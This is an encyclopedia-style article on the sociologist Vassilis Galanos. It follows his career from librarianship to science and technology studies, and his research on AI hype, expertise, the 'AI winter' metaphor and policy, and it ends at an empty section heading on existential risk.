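# Vassilis Galanos: career and research on expectations about artificial intelligence

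## From librarianship to the study of AI, 2005–2017

Vassilis Galanos is a sociologist and historian of technology who studies how promises and fears about artificial intelligence (AI) arise, and who comes to be seen as qualified to voice them. Galanos, who accepts any pronoun, has been Lecturer in Digital Work at the University of Stirling, in Scotland, since 2024. On their university page, Galanos describes studying who has the right to speak about digital technologies, and how visions of the future shape what researchers, policymakers and the public say about those technologies now.

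Galanos trained as a librarian and information scientist before moving to science and technology studies (STS), the social-scientific study of how people make, fund, argue over and use science and technology. Most of their work combines two branches of STS.

The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises and forecasts about a technology affect funding, policy and research in the present. Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), draws on the sociologist Harro van Lente's account of a cycle in which promises turn into requirements. Someone claims that a technology is possible. Nobody can check the claim without trying to build the technology, so sponsors who find the claim credible fund the attempt, and the promise becomes a task that researchers have to carry out.

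The name "artificial intelligence" is an example. In an episode of the Scottish Graduate School of Social Science's podcast *When Disciplines Meet*, Galanos recounts that researchers in the 1950s called their subject "automata studies", but a call for papers under that name failed to attract the work on brains and intelligence they wanted. In 1955 they applied for summer school funding under the new, grander name, and got it. Afterwards, some of the participants said the field should be called "complex information processing". The organisers evidently chose "artificial intelligence" for its effect on a funder, though it is unclear from the story whether the funder would have refused the duller name.

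The other branch, studies of expertise and experience, examines what knowledge and practice make someone an expert, and on which questions. Its founders, Harry Collins and Robert Evans, hold that people become experts by spending time among those who already practise a skill. On that view, a physicist's standing in physics does not carry over to computing. Galanos connects the two branches in a loop in which a forecaster's standing gives their forecasts weight, and making forecasts that others believe raises that standing.

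Two more terms recur throughout their work. Hype, as Galanos uses the word, means collectively shared, amplified claims about an emerging technology, whether hopeful or fearful. Such claims need not be false, and Galanos objects to contrasting hype with "facts" because hype helps determine what people take the facts to be. An AI winter, as usually described, is a period when trust in AI research and funding for it collapsed after unmet promises. Most accounts list two, beginning in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, and some add an earlier one in 1966, after a damning report on machine translation. In their doctoral research, Galanos went on to dispute the whole account of AI's history as a series of seasons.

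### Thessaloniki and Copenhagen

Galanos took a first degree in librarianship and information systems at the Alexander Technological Education Institution of Thessaloniki from 2005 to 2010. Stella Korobili supervised their thesis, "The Impact of Information on Cultural Product", which Galanos presented again in November 2011 when outside assessors came to evaluate the department. Galanos then took a master's degree in information science and cultural communication at the University of Copenhagen's Royal School of Library and Information Science from 2012 to 2014. Compulsory military service (2011–2012) and non-academic jobs during the Greek economic crisis (2010 and 2014–2016) account for the gaps in their academic record.

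Jens-Erik Mai supervised the Copenhagen thesis, "Information Revolution: Postlude to a Past Future". Galanos worked on the same idea in *The Librarian's Equilibrium*, a paper for the 2014 Bobcatsss symposium on library and information science in Barcelona. Galanos (2014) complains that writers in many fields use the phrase "information revolution" without an agreed definition, and tries to supply one.

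It begins with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition of information as one or more data that are well formed and have meaning. Galanos adds that the less probable a thing is, the more it informs. For "revolution" they draw on several thinkers. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, held that people usually recognise a shift of world view only afterwards. Floridi describes a series of demotions in which Copernicus moved humans from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the living world, and Freud from command of their own minds. In the latest, brought about by Alan Turing and the computer, humans stopped being stand-alone creatures and became nodes in an environment of information. The Czech-born media philosopher Vilém Flusser describes the worker as a fixed point surrounded by tools until industry made the machine the fixed point, with workers around it. Manuel Castells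 and Bruno Latour, sociologists of networks, add that people and things take shape together.

From this, Galanos builds a three-part definition. An information revolution follows the industrial revolution and absorbs all earlier ones; it rests on structures in which humans, tools, machines and networks are interchangeable; and it matters because societies and their technologies continually interact in making and judging meaningful information, while storage keeps growing. The definition is so broad that it is hard to think of a modern technology it would exclude, and Galanos partly concedes this by leaving it open to change or rejection. The paper is relevant to Galanos's later work because it deals with a popular phrase that nobody can define precisely. Some years later, Galanos met the same problem with "AI" and studied the disagreement over the term instead of trying to supply a definition.

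### Two philosophers and a forecast

In July 2014 Galanos spoke about Floridi and Flusser together at the conference of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy. The written version, *Floridi/Flusser* (2016), appeared in a Springer volume of selected papers from the conference. It borrows its plan from Plutarch, who wrote the lives of eminent Greeks and Romans in pairs. Galanos dedicated both the Thessaloniki thesis and the Copenhagen thesis to the memory of Flusser, a favourite, who died in 1991.

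In *Floridi/Flusser*, Galanos matches the two men's vocabularies term by term. Flusser's "functionary" is a person bound to machines so closely that neither works alone. The robot does only what the human wants, but the human can want only what the robot can do. Floridi's "inforg", or informational organism, is a similar idea from a generation later. By his rough test, anyone who spends more time connected than asleep is an inforg. Flusser's "posthistory" is an age in which computer codes displace linear written text, while Floridi's "hyperhistory" is the condition of societies that depend on information technology for their welfare. Both men also saw that such societies would have to learn to delete information as well as store it.

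Flusser hoped that a playful attitude would save people from turning into robots themselves, while Floridi thinks play for its own sake shows too little care for the informational environment that people share.

Galanos uses the comparison to argue that people behave more and more like artificial intelligences, and artificial intelligences function more and more like people, until at some point the difference between them carries no ethical weight. A being's moral standing then depends on whether it carries information, whatever it is made of. This argument depends on accepting Floridi's ethics, which already treats existence as information as the basic value. It gives little reason to agree to a reader who thinks that suffering or consciousness is what counts.

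Galanos treats Flusser's writings of the 1980s as hypotheses, calls them almost prophetic, and presents Floridi's descriptions of the present as proof that they came true. One philosopher's agreement with another is weak evidence that a prediction came true. Galanos's later method is nearly the opposite. In the doctoral thesis, Galanos sets aside whether AI's promises can come true and studies how people form them, pass them on and use them.

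### How AI became the subject

Galanos's first listed talk with AI in its title was in January 2015, during their years outside academia. They gave it in Greek at a conference on Aristotle in Thessaloniki. The main title translates as "Post-Aristotelian Proposals in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", and the subtitle refers to slavery and freedom in a world where psyche, or soul, is not the chief value. The theme, as in the Floridi and Flusser paper, is the standing of humans and machines once the soul no longer ranks first.

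In 2015 and 2016, Galanos drafted proposals for a doctorate. AI was back in the news because of greater computing power and the mass of data internet users were producing. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz examined thirty years of *New York Times* coverage. They found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009 and had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of AI had grown.

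Galanos says in the thesis that the project began in 2016, when they observed that few AI specialists, meaning people who do the technical work of building AI systems, had taken part in policy discussions or in the questions that humanities scholars were asking about AI. That October, official bodies in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States each issued a report on AI and robotics. The Americans wanted research and private industry to work closely together, the Europeans wanted early regulation, and the British wanted to coordinate regulation with industrial development. Galanos noticed that all three had consulted AI specialists very little, and later wrote a paper on the famous outsiders whose warnings were included. This was true in 2016, but by 2018 and 2019, as the thesis acknowledges, official bodies in London and Brussels were taking more expert advice before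 they published.

Galanos explained the gap by drawing on C. P. Snow, the British scientist and novelist who argued in 1959 that scientists and literary intellectuals had become "two cultures", unable to talk to each other, and that the world's problems went unsolved as a result. In Galanos's version of the argument, policymakers and journalists use "AI" to mean an artefact that people either can or cannot control, while specialists use it to mean an approach or a general area of computing, changing the meaning to suit the task. Both groups take part in decisions about funding and regulation, but at a distance and under deadlines, with no time to consider each other's perspective. Old hopes and fears from myth, religion and science fiction make the misunderstanding worse.

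Snow's scheme describes that misunderstanding well, but it has only two groups, and Galanos's account has more. Galanos attributes public expectations in large part to journalists and celebrated commentators, who are neither specialists nor officials.

In the podcast, recorded after the move to Stirling, Galanos gives a more personal account. They describe themselves as an information scientist by training, with some technical grounding in how computers and databases work, who was soon "captured by the love of the sociology". They recall students of information science asking whether their subject belonged to the humanities or to computer science. In STS, Galanos met another form of this question, whether a scholar should start with technical knowledge and move on to sociology, or the other way round. "At some point", Galanos says, AI and its hype came in.

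The two accounts are compatible, and the early papers lend some support to each. The Barcelona paper of 2014 opens with the question about information science and the humanities that Galanos recalls in the podcast, so they were already asking it at the time. The dates suggest that Galanos became interested in AI before turning to sociology, although the podcast gives the opposite impression. Galanos gave the Aristotle talk more than a year before enrolling in an STS programme, and had also begun work on the doctoral proposals by then. It seems more likely that an interest in AI, at first philosophical, was part of what led them to STS.

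### The singularity and the press

Galanos moved to the University of Edinburgh in 2016 for a one-year MSc by Research in science, technology and innovation studies. The degree combined training in social research methods with a course on science, knowledge and expertise. Catherine Heeney supervised their thesis, "Negative Portrayals of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Online Press", which critically examined the singularity argument from the perspective of science and technology studies (STS).

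The singularity is a supposed future point at which AI "outstrips human cognitive capacities" (Goode 2018, *Life, but not as we know it*). Its proponents expect AI's humanlike abilities to grow exponentially until they reach it. In their doctoral thesis, Galanos calls this argument fairly unsubstantiated and remarks that what really grew exponentially after 2017 was the number of policy documents about AI. They also observe that the idea was popular enough to mobilise people against it. This makes it a natural case for the sociology of expectations, because a forecast can have effects whatever its merits. Galanos chose to study negative coverage. Fast and Horvitz counted more hopeful coverage than fearful, though several of the main worries were growing.

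Their first journal article on the subject, *Singularitarianism and schizophrenia* (Galanos, 2017), appeared online in October 2016, near the start of the Edinburgh year. In it, Galanos asks why views of AI's future had split so sharply into hope and dread, and draws on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson for an answer. Bateson used "schismogenesis" to describe how two groups drive each other further apart, each reacting to the other's reactions. Galanos uses the term to trace how early scientific talk of a "symbiosis" between man and machine gave way to hostility and eventually to plans for defence against superintelligent machines.

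Bateson's "double bind" is the position of someone who keeps receiving contradictory messages and cannot escape them, and he thought it helped to explain schizophrenia. Galanos extends the idea to humanity as a whole, arguing that people hear constantly and intensely from both AI's proponents and its opponents, and as a result show something like the symptoms of a collective schizophrenia. This hypothesis rests on an analogy, and testing it would require knowing how the messages affected the people who received them. Many readers may have ignored both sides.

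In the article, Galanos also makes an ethical case for treating natural and artificial agents as beings of the same basic kind. They borrow from Floridi, virtue ethics and Rinri, which they describe as a Japanese animist doctrine, and offer this shared status as a reason not to regard future artificial agents as a threat to human existence. As a remedy, they make the startling recommendation that humanity grow used to danger and to its own possible extinction, as the natural and the artificial blur together and a wholly non-organic intelligence follows. The two positions are consistent only if a gradual merging that ends in the disappearance of humans does not count as a threat, and most people worried about AI would say it does.

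Galanos was still pursuing the older interests in January 2017, with a talk in Tampere, Finland, on the "replacement" of humans and the moral value of human and nonhuman inforgs. The doctoral project was more empirical. When proposing it, Galanos found hardly any research on what AI specialists thought about the future of their field. Many outsiders were commenting on the subject but few specialists were, so Galanos decided to interview the specialists.

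## The Edinburgh doctorate and its findings, 2017–2023

Galanos started a PhD in STS at the University of Edinburgh in 2017 and funded it themselves with help from relatives. Gill Haddow and Robin Williams supervised the work. Shannon Vallor was the internal examiner, and Kornelia Konrad, a sociologist of expectations, was the external examiner. Galanos credits Vallor with prompting a closer look at the promises made about AI in recent years, a period historians had barely studied.

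Galanos signed the thesis's declaration of authorship in February 2022 and deposited the thesis in March 2023. The university's repository gives July 2023 as the date of issue. The deposited text mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so Galanos must have revised it after signing the declaration.

### Expanding expertise

While still working on the doctorate, Galanos published *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), a paper on famous outsiders' warnings about AI. It lists, in date order, statements from 2014 to 2018 that presented AI as a threat to human existence, including some by the cosmologist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The journal *Technology Analysis & Strategic Management* published the paper online in September 2018 and in print in April 2019.

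Galanos calls such people "expanding experts" because they earned their authority in one field and use the prestige to speak for another. Collins and Evans had mostly studied relations between scientists and the lay public, and Galanos added the movement of experts between fields. Galanos also traced the warnings from the press into EU, UK and US policy documents, and again found few AI specialists taking part. Galanos recommends bringing specialists into policymaking and researching both the networks among the famous commentators and the origins and purposes of the new institutes that study future risks.

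In the thesis, Galanos notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had ties to four of these institutes, and that Hawking warned about AI at the opening of one of them. In *AI hype and experts*, a talk given during the doctorate, Galanos (2019) questioned the expertise behind the data in Bostrom's book. Galanos returned to existential risk in a 2024 lecture.

A chronology can show that a warning came before a policy document and, where the document cites the warning, that its drafters knew of it. Showing that the warning changed the policy is harder, because that requires some idea of what the drafters would have written otherwise. Commentators and officials may also have been reacting to the same thing, such as the conspicuous successes in these years of machine learning, in which programs find patterns in large amounts of data. Galanos seems aware of the difficulty, and remarks in the thesis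 that the similarity between the three official reports of October 2016 leaves a suspicion of "hidden variables". Successive drafts of the reports, or interviews with the people who wrote them, would be better evidence of influence.

The finding that specialists were missing is more secure, since it does not depend on a causal claim. But the remedy may achieve less than Galanos hoped. The specialists Galanos later interviewed agreed that people like them had little part in regulating their own work, but they showed little desire to be involved. Galanos also acknowledges that some specialists have been drawn to the story of a coming singularity, so a committee of specialists might still warn of extinction.

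### Designing the study

Galanos set three research questions. One was how AI's practical development relates to the hopes and fears around it, especially in how people define and fund the field. Another was how far the judgements of people who do not build AI affect specialists' plans. The last was what the history of AI's names and promises could explain about its current rebranding.

To answer them, Galanos combined documents with interviews. The documents date from 1955 to 2021, and Galanos focused on two earlier periods of hype (1960–1975 and 1980–1990) and the quieter years between them. The documentary research began as an ordinary literature review and grew when Galanos found existing histories too linear, many of them written by AI enthusiasts. Some of the record was lost in 2002, when a fire destroyed the AI library of Edinburgh's School of Informatics, with about 5,000 books and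 35,000 research papers.

Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists. Nineteen worked at a single centre for AI and robotics that two universities in the same British city ran jointly, and interviewees recommended most of the other six. Twenty of the 25 were lecturers or professors, 16 had strong links with industry, and four were women. Seven remembered the supposed AI winter of the 1990s, and three remembered the one before it. Galanos also wrote to another 25 people, but one declined and 24 never answered. The abstract dates the interviews to 2017–2019 and the methods chapter to 2017–2020.

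Galanos gave the interviewees joke pseudonyms that hint at their work ("Otto Sensious" works on computer vision) and let them correct their transcripts. The corrections made the record more exact but presumably less candid, although anonymity encouraged candour. One man pointed at the recorder before telling his best story, to make sure the promise of confidentiality covered it.

At least five people replied to the invitation by saying they were not exactly AI experts. Galanos judged that they knew more than others who had accepted without hesitation. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had called this pattern a "certainty trough". People who build a technology know its weaknesses, and people far from it are also doubtful, so those in between, who know it partially, are the most confident.

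The sample is small, British and almost entirely academic. Galanos acknowledges that much of the promise-making about AI happens in private companies and military projects, which the interviews hardly cover, and that the people who label data for AI systems are missing. All the interviews took place before generative AI, which produces text and images on request, came into wide public use. The deposited thesis includes generative AI in its list of applications, but nobody in it describes working in a field whose products hundreds of millions of people use directly. Galanos argues that the historical material makes the findings general enough to be useful elsewhere. That is reasonable for how British researchers seek grants, but less so for companies that make promises to investors and customers.

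### Disagreement over what AI is

Galanos asked the specialists whether they could define AI, and their answers differed. Some of the older ones had a definition and felt a sense of loss. "Theodore Prover", who worked on programs that prove theorems by explicit logical rules, recalled that machine learning researchers in the 1980s wanted to keep their distance from AI. Now, he said, they were taking it over and people like him were sidelined. "Ravi Autonomaskar", who works on self-driving vehicles, said that AI, like biology, is the study of a kind of thing, and disliked hearing people talk about "an AI".

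Others thought the attempt hopeless. "Dalia Virtualia", who builds virtual characters, called intelligence a social label. She said that five hundred years ago a person who could do long division belonged to an elite, while a computer now does it millions of times a second and impresses nobody. "Marta Objectividez" could define her own specialism, computer vision, in a sentence but did not know how to define AI. A designer of robotic pets remembered forty European roboticists spending half an hour of a meeting on the word "sentience".

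In Galanos's experience, policymakers tend to assume that AI is one thing and that one expert can speak for all of it. Sensious based his definition of AI on reasoning about what the senses take in, and Galanos suggests that a hypothetical funding committee advised by Sensious might therefore spend more on sensing. The vagueness of the term seems to do less harm inside the laboratory. "Wolfgang Swarmroboter", who works on robot swarms, said he did not need definitions as long as the work was interesting and produced something.

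Galanos had already taken a more radical position in *Artificial Intelligence Does Not Exist*, a 2018 paper presented at a computing congress in Poznań, and restated it in a 2025 video interview, *Does AI Even Exist?* Galanos rejects the division between natural and artificial, and treats intelligence as arising from relations among people, their tools and their surroundings, as a spider's hunting depends on its web. If all intelligence is like that, there is no separate artificial kind. The claim is about the words "artificial" and "intelligence", not about what the machines can do.

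### Promises in grant applications

Specialists told Galanos that hype could damage their work by leading people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating to get money. Virtualia described a psychologist colleague who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. The university's technical staff warned him against promising speech recognition, which did not then work on children's voices. But the social scientists who reviewed his proposal in an internal competition would not pass it without speech interaction.

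"Aaron Auticous", a veteran of the 1980s, defended the grand predictions of AI's founders as "motivational statements" that drew people into the field. He thought politicians mistake them for forecasts. "Lloyd Fluidic", who was more cynical, said his group takes grant money for one project and uses it for another, because British grants arrive as a block with no later checks. He added that senior researchers advise the research councils on what to fund, then apply under calls that use the researchers' own wording.

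"Connie Converse", a professor who works on conversational AI, found that reviewers at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, were quick to punish overselling, while the European Research Council wanted visions. The interviews show that researchers feel pressure to exaggerate and talk about it frankly in private, but not how much they exaggerate. Measuring that would require comparing applications with results, and Galanos notes that much of the project material is confidential.

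In 2013 David Willetts, the British science minister, published *Eight Great Technologies*, a report accompanied by £1.5 billion of extra capital spending on science. According to Fluidic, there were seven technologies until a senior roboticist happened to sit next to Willetts on a train to London and persuaded him to add robotics and AI. Galanos uses the story in the thesis to show how informal persuasion can become national policy, but admits that the meeting may not have been pure chance. Fluidic was repeating a colleague's story, so it is weak evidence of what happened on the train, though better evidence of how researchers believe funding works.

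Galanos uses this material to distinguish "explorers", who want to understand intelligence, from "exploiters", who fit their work to whatever money is available. Most interviewees did some of both. "Douglas Medicliff" had grants for medical applications and spent his spare time on the ideas that really interested him.

Galanos then combines the findings in a triangular model of concepts, motives and promises, each of which affects the other two. A researcher who wants a grant (motive) has a reason to call statistical work "AI" (concept), and the name raises expectations of what the work will achieve (promise). Those expectations attract more money and more people who want to use the name. An early draft included regulation as a fourth element, but Galanos cut it for lack of space. The model is a useful checklist for studying a technology, but it would be hard to refute because it allows influence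 in every direction and does not predict which will be strongest.

### The robot in the supermarket

The model fits a story that Galanos tells near the start of the thesis and heard separately from two researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. The university's Interaction Lab programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot that recognises facial expressions, to help shoppers, and tested it at a local supermarket, Margiotta. Customers were enthusiastic at first, but the robot could not hold a conversation over the background noise and hardly moved, which made many people uncomfortable. After a week the owners asked the university to take it back. The researchers found the trial useful because they learned what to improve.

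On 21 January 2018 the *Herald* in Scotland published a balanced report on the robot. At 7.30 the next morning a business magazine announced that a supermarket had "hired" the robot and then "fired" it. By two in the afternoon the *Mirror*, *The Times* and the *Telegraph* had published versions of the story, and by the end of the month a pan-African news channel had reported that the robot had been "sacked". The manufacturer complained to the researchers about the bad publicity.

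Equipment in a trial had come to be seen as an employee (the concept), who could be dismissed for failing to do what people expected (the promise). The laboratory wanted feedback and the newspapers wanted readers. Galanos and the two researchers thought the coverage caught on because people were already discussing whether robots could have rights. Three months earlier, Saudi Arabia had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia.

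The headlines were partly accurate. Several said that the robot had scared or alarmed customers, and Galanos also reports that it made many of them uncomfortable. The claims that it had been hired and fired were false. Galanos gives the hour at which each article appeared, which makes the case good evidence of how quickly journalists can turn a test into a drama. It is weak evidence that hype changes research, because the only consequence Galanos records is an awkward exchange with a manufacturer.

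### Against the AI winter

Galanos began the doctorate guided by the possibility of a new AI winter, and ended by rejecting the metaphor. Galanos argues that AI is a bundle of techniques, many of which kept developing while the name was out of favour. Talk of seasons also suggests that another winter is bound to come. Commentators predicted one in 1984, 2008 and 2020, and Galanos thinks such forecasts may help cause the loss of confidence they describe.

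Much of the evidence concerns what AI research was called. In 1969 an American law, the Mansfield Amendment, limited research funding to work with a direct military use. In a 1973 report for the British government, the applied mathematician James Lighthill found that AI had not delivered what its researchers promised. Researchers in the 1970s carried on with speech recognition and "expert systems", programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. In the 1980s Britain's Alvey programme put large sums into similar work under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Auticous, who had Alvey funding, told Galanos that "we weren't allowed to call it AI" and that he had never seen so much research funding since. "Matt McMeister" took a master's degree in AI in the early 1990s, in the middle of the supposed second winter, and noticed nothing unusual. Around 2000, Converse chose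 informatics as the title of her degree because AI sounded old-fashioned.

Galanos describes hype about AI as migrating between social groups, whereas the usual account has it disappearing and returning. When researchers stopped using the name "AI" in the late 1970s, philosophers, psychologists, artists and popular writers took up the subject and kept the excitement going. Writers on the singularity did much the same in the 2000s, while computer scientists built the collections of labelled images later used to train neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and are loosely modelled on brain cells. After 2009, neural network researchers adopted the name "AI".

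This argument has merit, and it explains where the techniques behind each revival came from, which the seasonal story leaves puzzling. But research can continue while trust and funding are falling. People hide a name when using it harms them, so the rebranding is itself a sign that the slumps were real. Some of Galanos's interviewees also described slumps. "Isaac Cognispatious", who was at Edinburgh when Lighthill was writing, thought the report's effect exaggerated but still remembered a short "winter of nobody winning". "Evan Replicautious" could not get wealthy investors to back an AI-run fund in 2007 and 2008. Losses also varied across the field, and "Edmond Intelligendson" believed that Lighthill's report had ended early work on neural networks. Figures for funding and jobs in each branch of the field would be better evidence on this than the history of its names. Galanos's case is strongest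 against the idea of a regular cycle affecting all of AI at once.

Galanos has continued the argument since the doctorate. Galanos (2025) disagreed with the computing historian Jonathan Grudin in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, a seminar at the University of Bristol that July. Grudin had proposed that AI's winters were summers for human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and vice versa. Galanos replied that AI and the internet developed together and depended on each other throughout.

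The seminar used three cases. The earliest was packet switching, which sends data across a network in small pieces. It gave rise to methods for organising digital objects that later shaped the data structures neural networks needed. The second was ImageNet, a huge set of labelled pictures that researchers used to train and test image recognition. Its categories came from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and it was developed when "Web 2.0" was the fashionable term, before "AI" came to mean mainly machine learning. The most recent was the use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as commercial search tools. Galanos also coined "hybernetics" for a view of technology's history in which several stories about the future overlap and add to one another's hype.

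ImageNet is the most persuasive of the three, because the collection would have been very hard to assemble without an internet full of photographs. The search example shows how closely companies have now joined the two technologies, but it offers little evidence about the 1970s. Galanos hopes that this joint history will protect people from what the policy scholar Steve Rayner called "novelty traps", where the apparent newness lies more in the language than in the technology. The history should help counter claims that AI came from nowhere, but it is less useful for judging a particular system, since a system with a long history may still do things that none of its predecessors could.

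## Teaching, research posts and collaborators at Edinburgh, 2017–2024

Galanos taught at Edinburgh throughout the doctorate and, from 2022, held a series of short research and teaching contracts there. Much of this work was connected with the Edinburgh Futures Institute (EFI), which brings people from different disciplines together to work on complex public issues. EFI hosted two of the research projects, supported a group Galanos co-founded, and offered a course Galanos ran.

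### Tutoring and the AI Ethics and Society group

From 2017 to 2020, Galanos tutored on the undergraduate course Technology in Society. The next year they worked on two courses about the internet and society, one of them for postgraduates. In 2021–22 they returned to Technology in Society and also worked on a course about science, nature and the environment.

Galanos founded the AI Ethics and Society group with SJ Bennett, Benedetta Catanzariti and Yazmin Morlet Corti. The directory entry *AI Ethics & Society, Edinburgh (AIES)*, from Mapping the Arts and Humanities, dates the group to 2018 and lists fortnightly talks, reading groups, screenings and workshops, with support from EFI. Bennett had a master's degree in AI and had worked as a data analyst for the National Health Service. According to The New Real's *SJ Bennett*, their doctoral research used interviews and ethnography to study AI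 specialists' values, which made it similar to Galanos's own.

In November 2019 the group screened the BBC's 1973 debate on James Lighthill's report, with an introduction by Galanos on "How to Survive a New AI Winter". Galanos was then still using the winter metaphor, which they would reject in their thesis. AI Ethics & Society's call for papers, *CPAIE20*, invited work on the hidden costs of AI in healthcare, AI's effect on the climate and the history of how people have framed AI, for a conference planned for April 2020. Shannon Vallor, later Galanos's internal examiner, was to be a keynote speaker. The group also ran events for doctoral students. EFI's *Building a Community of Early Career Researchers* describes one in 2022 that paired students with mentors because people working on AI ethics at Edinburgh were scattered across departments.

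In June 2024 the group held a symposium called "AI as the Broken Machine". Carter, in *Symposium*, reported that Bennett opened it by asking for whom AI is disruptive, and that Srravya Chandhiramowuli described the people in India who label the data AI systems learn from. Galanos's thesis interviews did not include such workers. Galanos counts more than 60 events in all. The count is little evidence of the group's influence, but the group has continued beyond Galanos's time as a student and now includes researchers at Durham and Stirling.

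### Trade unions and large collective papers

Galanos began advising trade unionists during their doctorate. In November 2020 they were a foresight adviser at a scenarios workshop run by the European Trade Union Institute, a research and training centre in Brussels. They returned in 2021 and 2023 as an expert on the institute's training course about AI, data and algorithms in the workplace. In September 2022 Galanos and the institute's Aida Ponce Del Castillo spoke at an Edinburgh symposium about the algorithms that govern gig work (short jobs often found through an app). These activities connect Galanos's research on AI with digital work, the subject of their later post at Stirling.

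Galanos also contributed to two papers with so many authors that neither is much of a guide to Galanos's own views. Yogesh Dwivedi and 34 co-authors (2021) covered AI's challenges and opportunities for research, practice and policy. R. Baumgartner and 25 co-authors (2023) gave social scientists' perspectives on fair AI in biomedical research and healthcare. Robin Williams, Galanos's doctoral supervisor, also co-wrote the second paper. He and Galanos had given a talk in 2021 on machine learning in radiology and the need to balance accuracy against instability.

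### Data Civics in Granton

From February to November 2022, Galanos was a Research Fellow on Data Civics, an EFI programme directed by the sociologist Liz McFall. The Economic and Social Research Council funded the programme's project in Granton, on Edinburgh's northern shore. EFI's *Supporting local acceleration in Granton through inclusive, data driven and participatory engagement* describes the project's two strands. The Inclusion Lab was meant to give community groups a larger part in the area's redevelopment, and the Civic Observatory was meant to develop ways of using public data from social media. Galanos worked mainly on the Observatory, interviewed local partners and planned how to join the two strands.

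The project's main report was EFI's *Community Leadership in North Edinburgh* (2023). James Henderson led the research and writing, while Galanos co-wrote the report, designed it and took the photographs. About 28,000 people lived in the area in 2019, up from 21,000 in 2004, and one in four lived in neighbourhoods among the most deprived tenth in Scotland. An earlier plan for the waterfront had largely collapsed after the financial crisis of 2007–8. The new plan was for around 3,500 homes, with a risk that rising prices would push existing residents out.

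The team held one-to-one conversations with 32 people from 29 local bodies, then two workshops attended by 27 people from 23 organisations. The first workshop was at granton:hub, a community organisation where Galanos has been a trustee. Participants said that local groups already worked well together, notably through a network formed during the pandemic, but lacked money, training for community leaders and long-term cooperation with public services.

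The team did not formally record the one-to-one conversations or draw on them directly, so the findings rest on the two workshops. People who run local organisations are well placed to describe a shortage of money but are less reliable judges of how well their own networks function. Residents who belong to no organisation might have given a different account. The workshops were also partly preparation for a larger research bid, which the report proposes with poverty as its main focus.

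The digital side of the project is less prominent in the report than the project's title in the grant suggests. Galanos returned to the digital side in a 2025 book chapter, "We don't do digital, we dig it all", written with McFall and four others.

### The New Real and the AI myths

Between June and November 2022, Galanos also worked as a research assistant at The New Real, a centre for research on AI and the arts. EFI's *The New Real* describes it as a partnership between the university, the Alan Turing Institute and Edinburgh's festivals, with a laboratory inside EFI. Edinburgh had cancelled its festivals in 2020 for the first time in 73 years, and the centre was studying how they could recover. Galanos led a literature review, helped to analyse the data and worked on guidance for festivals holding online or hybrid events. That September, they also supported the centre's exhibition at Ars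 Electronica, an art and technology festival in Linz, Austria.

Galanos appears to have written for The New Real's magazine some time before taking the post. *AI Myths Debunked*, written with Bennett, the computer scientist Ruth Aylett and the centre's Drew Hemment, exists in two versions. In the earlier, undated version, they reject five beliefs: that AI is like a person, that it thinks, that it learns as humans do, that it will take people's jobs, and that growing computer power will let machines surpass us. The later version, from 2024, discusses ChatGPT and adds a sixth myth, that AI is immaterial. The journal's page dates the article to October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so that date probably belongs to the earlier version.

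The article is strongest on what AI depends on. Face analysis systems trained on too few people of colour fail on dark skin. Much apparently automatic work relies on badly paid people, such as those who do small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and all of it needs data centres, minerals, water and electricity. On employment, Galanos and colleagues argue that earlier machines destroyed some jobs and created many others, and that people underestimate the judgement that work requires. The older version made this last point about "many manual jobs", which they changed to "many manual or cognitive jobs" after ChatGPT. The history of earlier machines is reassuring only if AI resembles them, which is disputed.

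The article's claims about what AI can do have dated badly. It says that AI programs are very specialised and fail in new contexts, but a single language model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss law. It also says that faster computers merely process the same data sooner. More computing power has in fact let developers train larger and much more capable models on more data. The article doubts that robots could become sentient because their batteries would run out, although it has just explained that AI runs in data centres with plenty of electricity.

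### Teaching with ChatGPT, and the journalism study

As a Teaching Fellow in 2022–2023, Galanos ran Technology in Society and Internet, Society and Economy, and shared responsibility for three other courses, including Data, Design and the City. Galanos supervised seven master's students and one undergraduate at Edinburgh, and received two nominations from students for accessible teaching awards.

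ChatGPT came out just as first-semester teaching was ending. Galanos used language models in class and described the experience in talks called "ChatGPTeaching or ChatGPCheating?". They proposed pre-empting the enemy "by making it an ally". Galanos says their teaching innovations in response to generative AI earned them a Senior Fellowship of the Higher Education Academy, a British professional award for university teachers.

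From November 2023 to May 2024, Galanos was a research assistant on BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), a national programme funded by the Arts and Humanities Research Council and led by Vallor and Ewa Luger, a professor of human-data interaction. Galanos worked with Bronwyn Jones, a BRAID researcher, on a study of generative AI and journalism for the British government's culture department. Bronwyn Jones had already reviewed the subject in 2023 with Luger and Rhianne Jones. For the new study, Galanos arranged interviews and focus groups, designed a survey and reviewed the literature.

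In *Generative AI & Journalism*, Galanos and Jones (2024) report that the experts they consulted saw generative AI mainly as making old problems worse. News organisations were already losing their business model and the public's trust, and false information was already spreading. The experts strongly favoured intervention, including more openness from AI companies about their systems, more education about the technology for journalists and the public, new standards, and stronger public policy and funding.

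The study records what informed people expected, and does not measure how much of a newspaper's lost revenue or readers' lost trust is due to AI. The finding is still useful to a government, because measures against the older problems would be worth taking even if the forecasts about AI turned out to be wrong. It also fits Galanos's general view that new technologies are less novel than people say, so it would be worth having researchers who do not share that view put the same question to experts.

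In 2024 Galanos was also Teaching Fellow in Technology Futures, responsible for the course Building Near Futures, which they ran with Hemment and Matjaz Vidmar. The course belonged to EFI, but a university biography from that February lists Galanos's post at Edinburgh College of Art. The same month, Galanos spoke at an EFI workshop about the adoption of generative AI in "casualised" higher education, where universities depend on staff with temporary contracts. Galanos also had a temporary contract until moving to Stirling later that year.

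### Existential risk and the objection from Hinton

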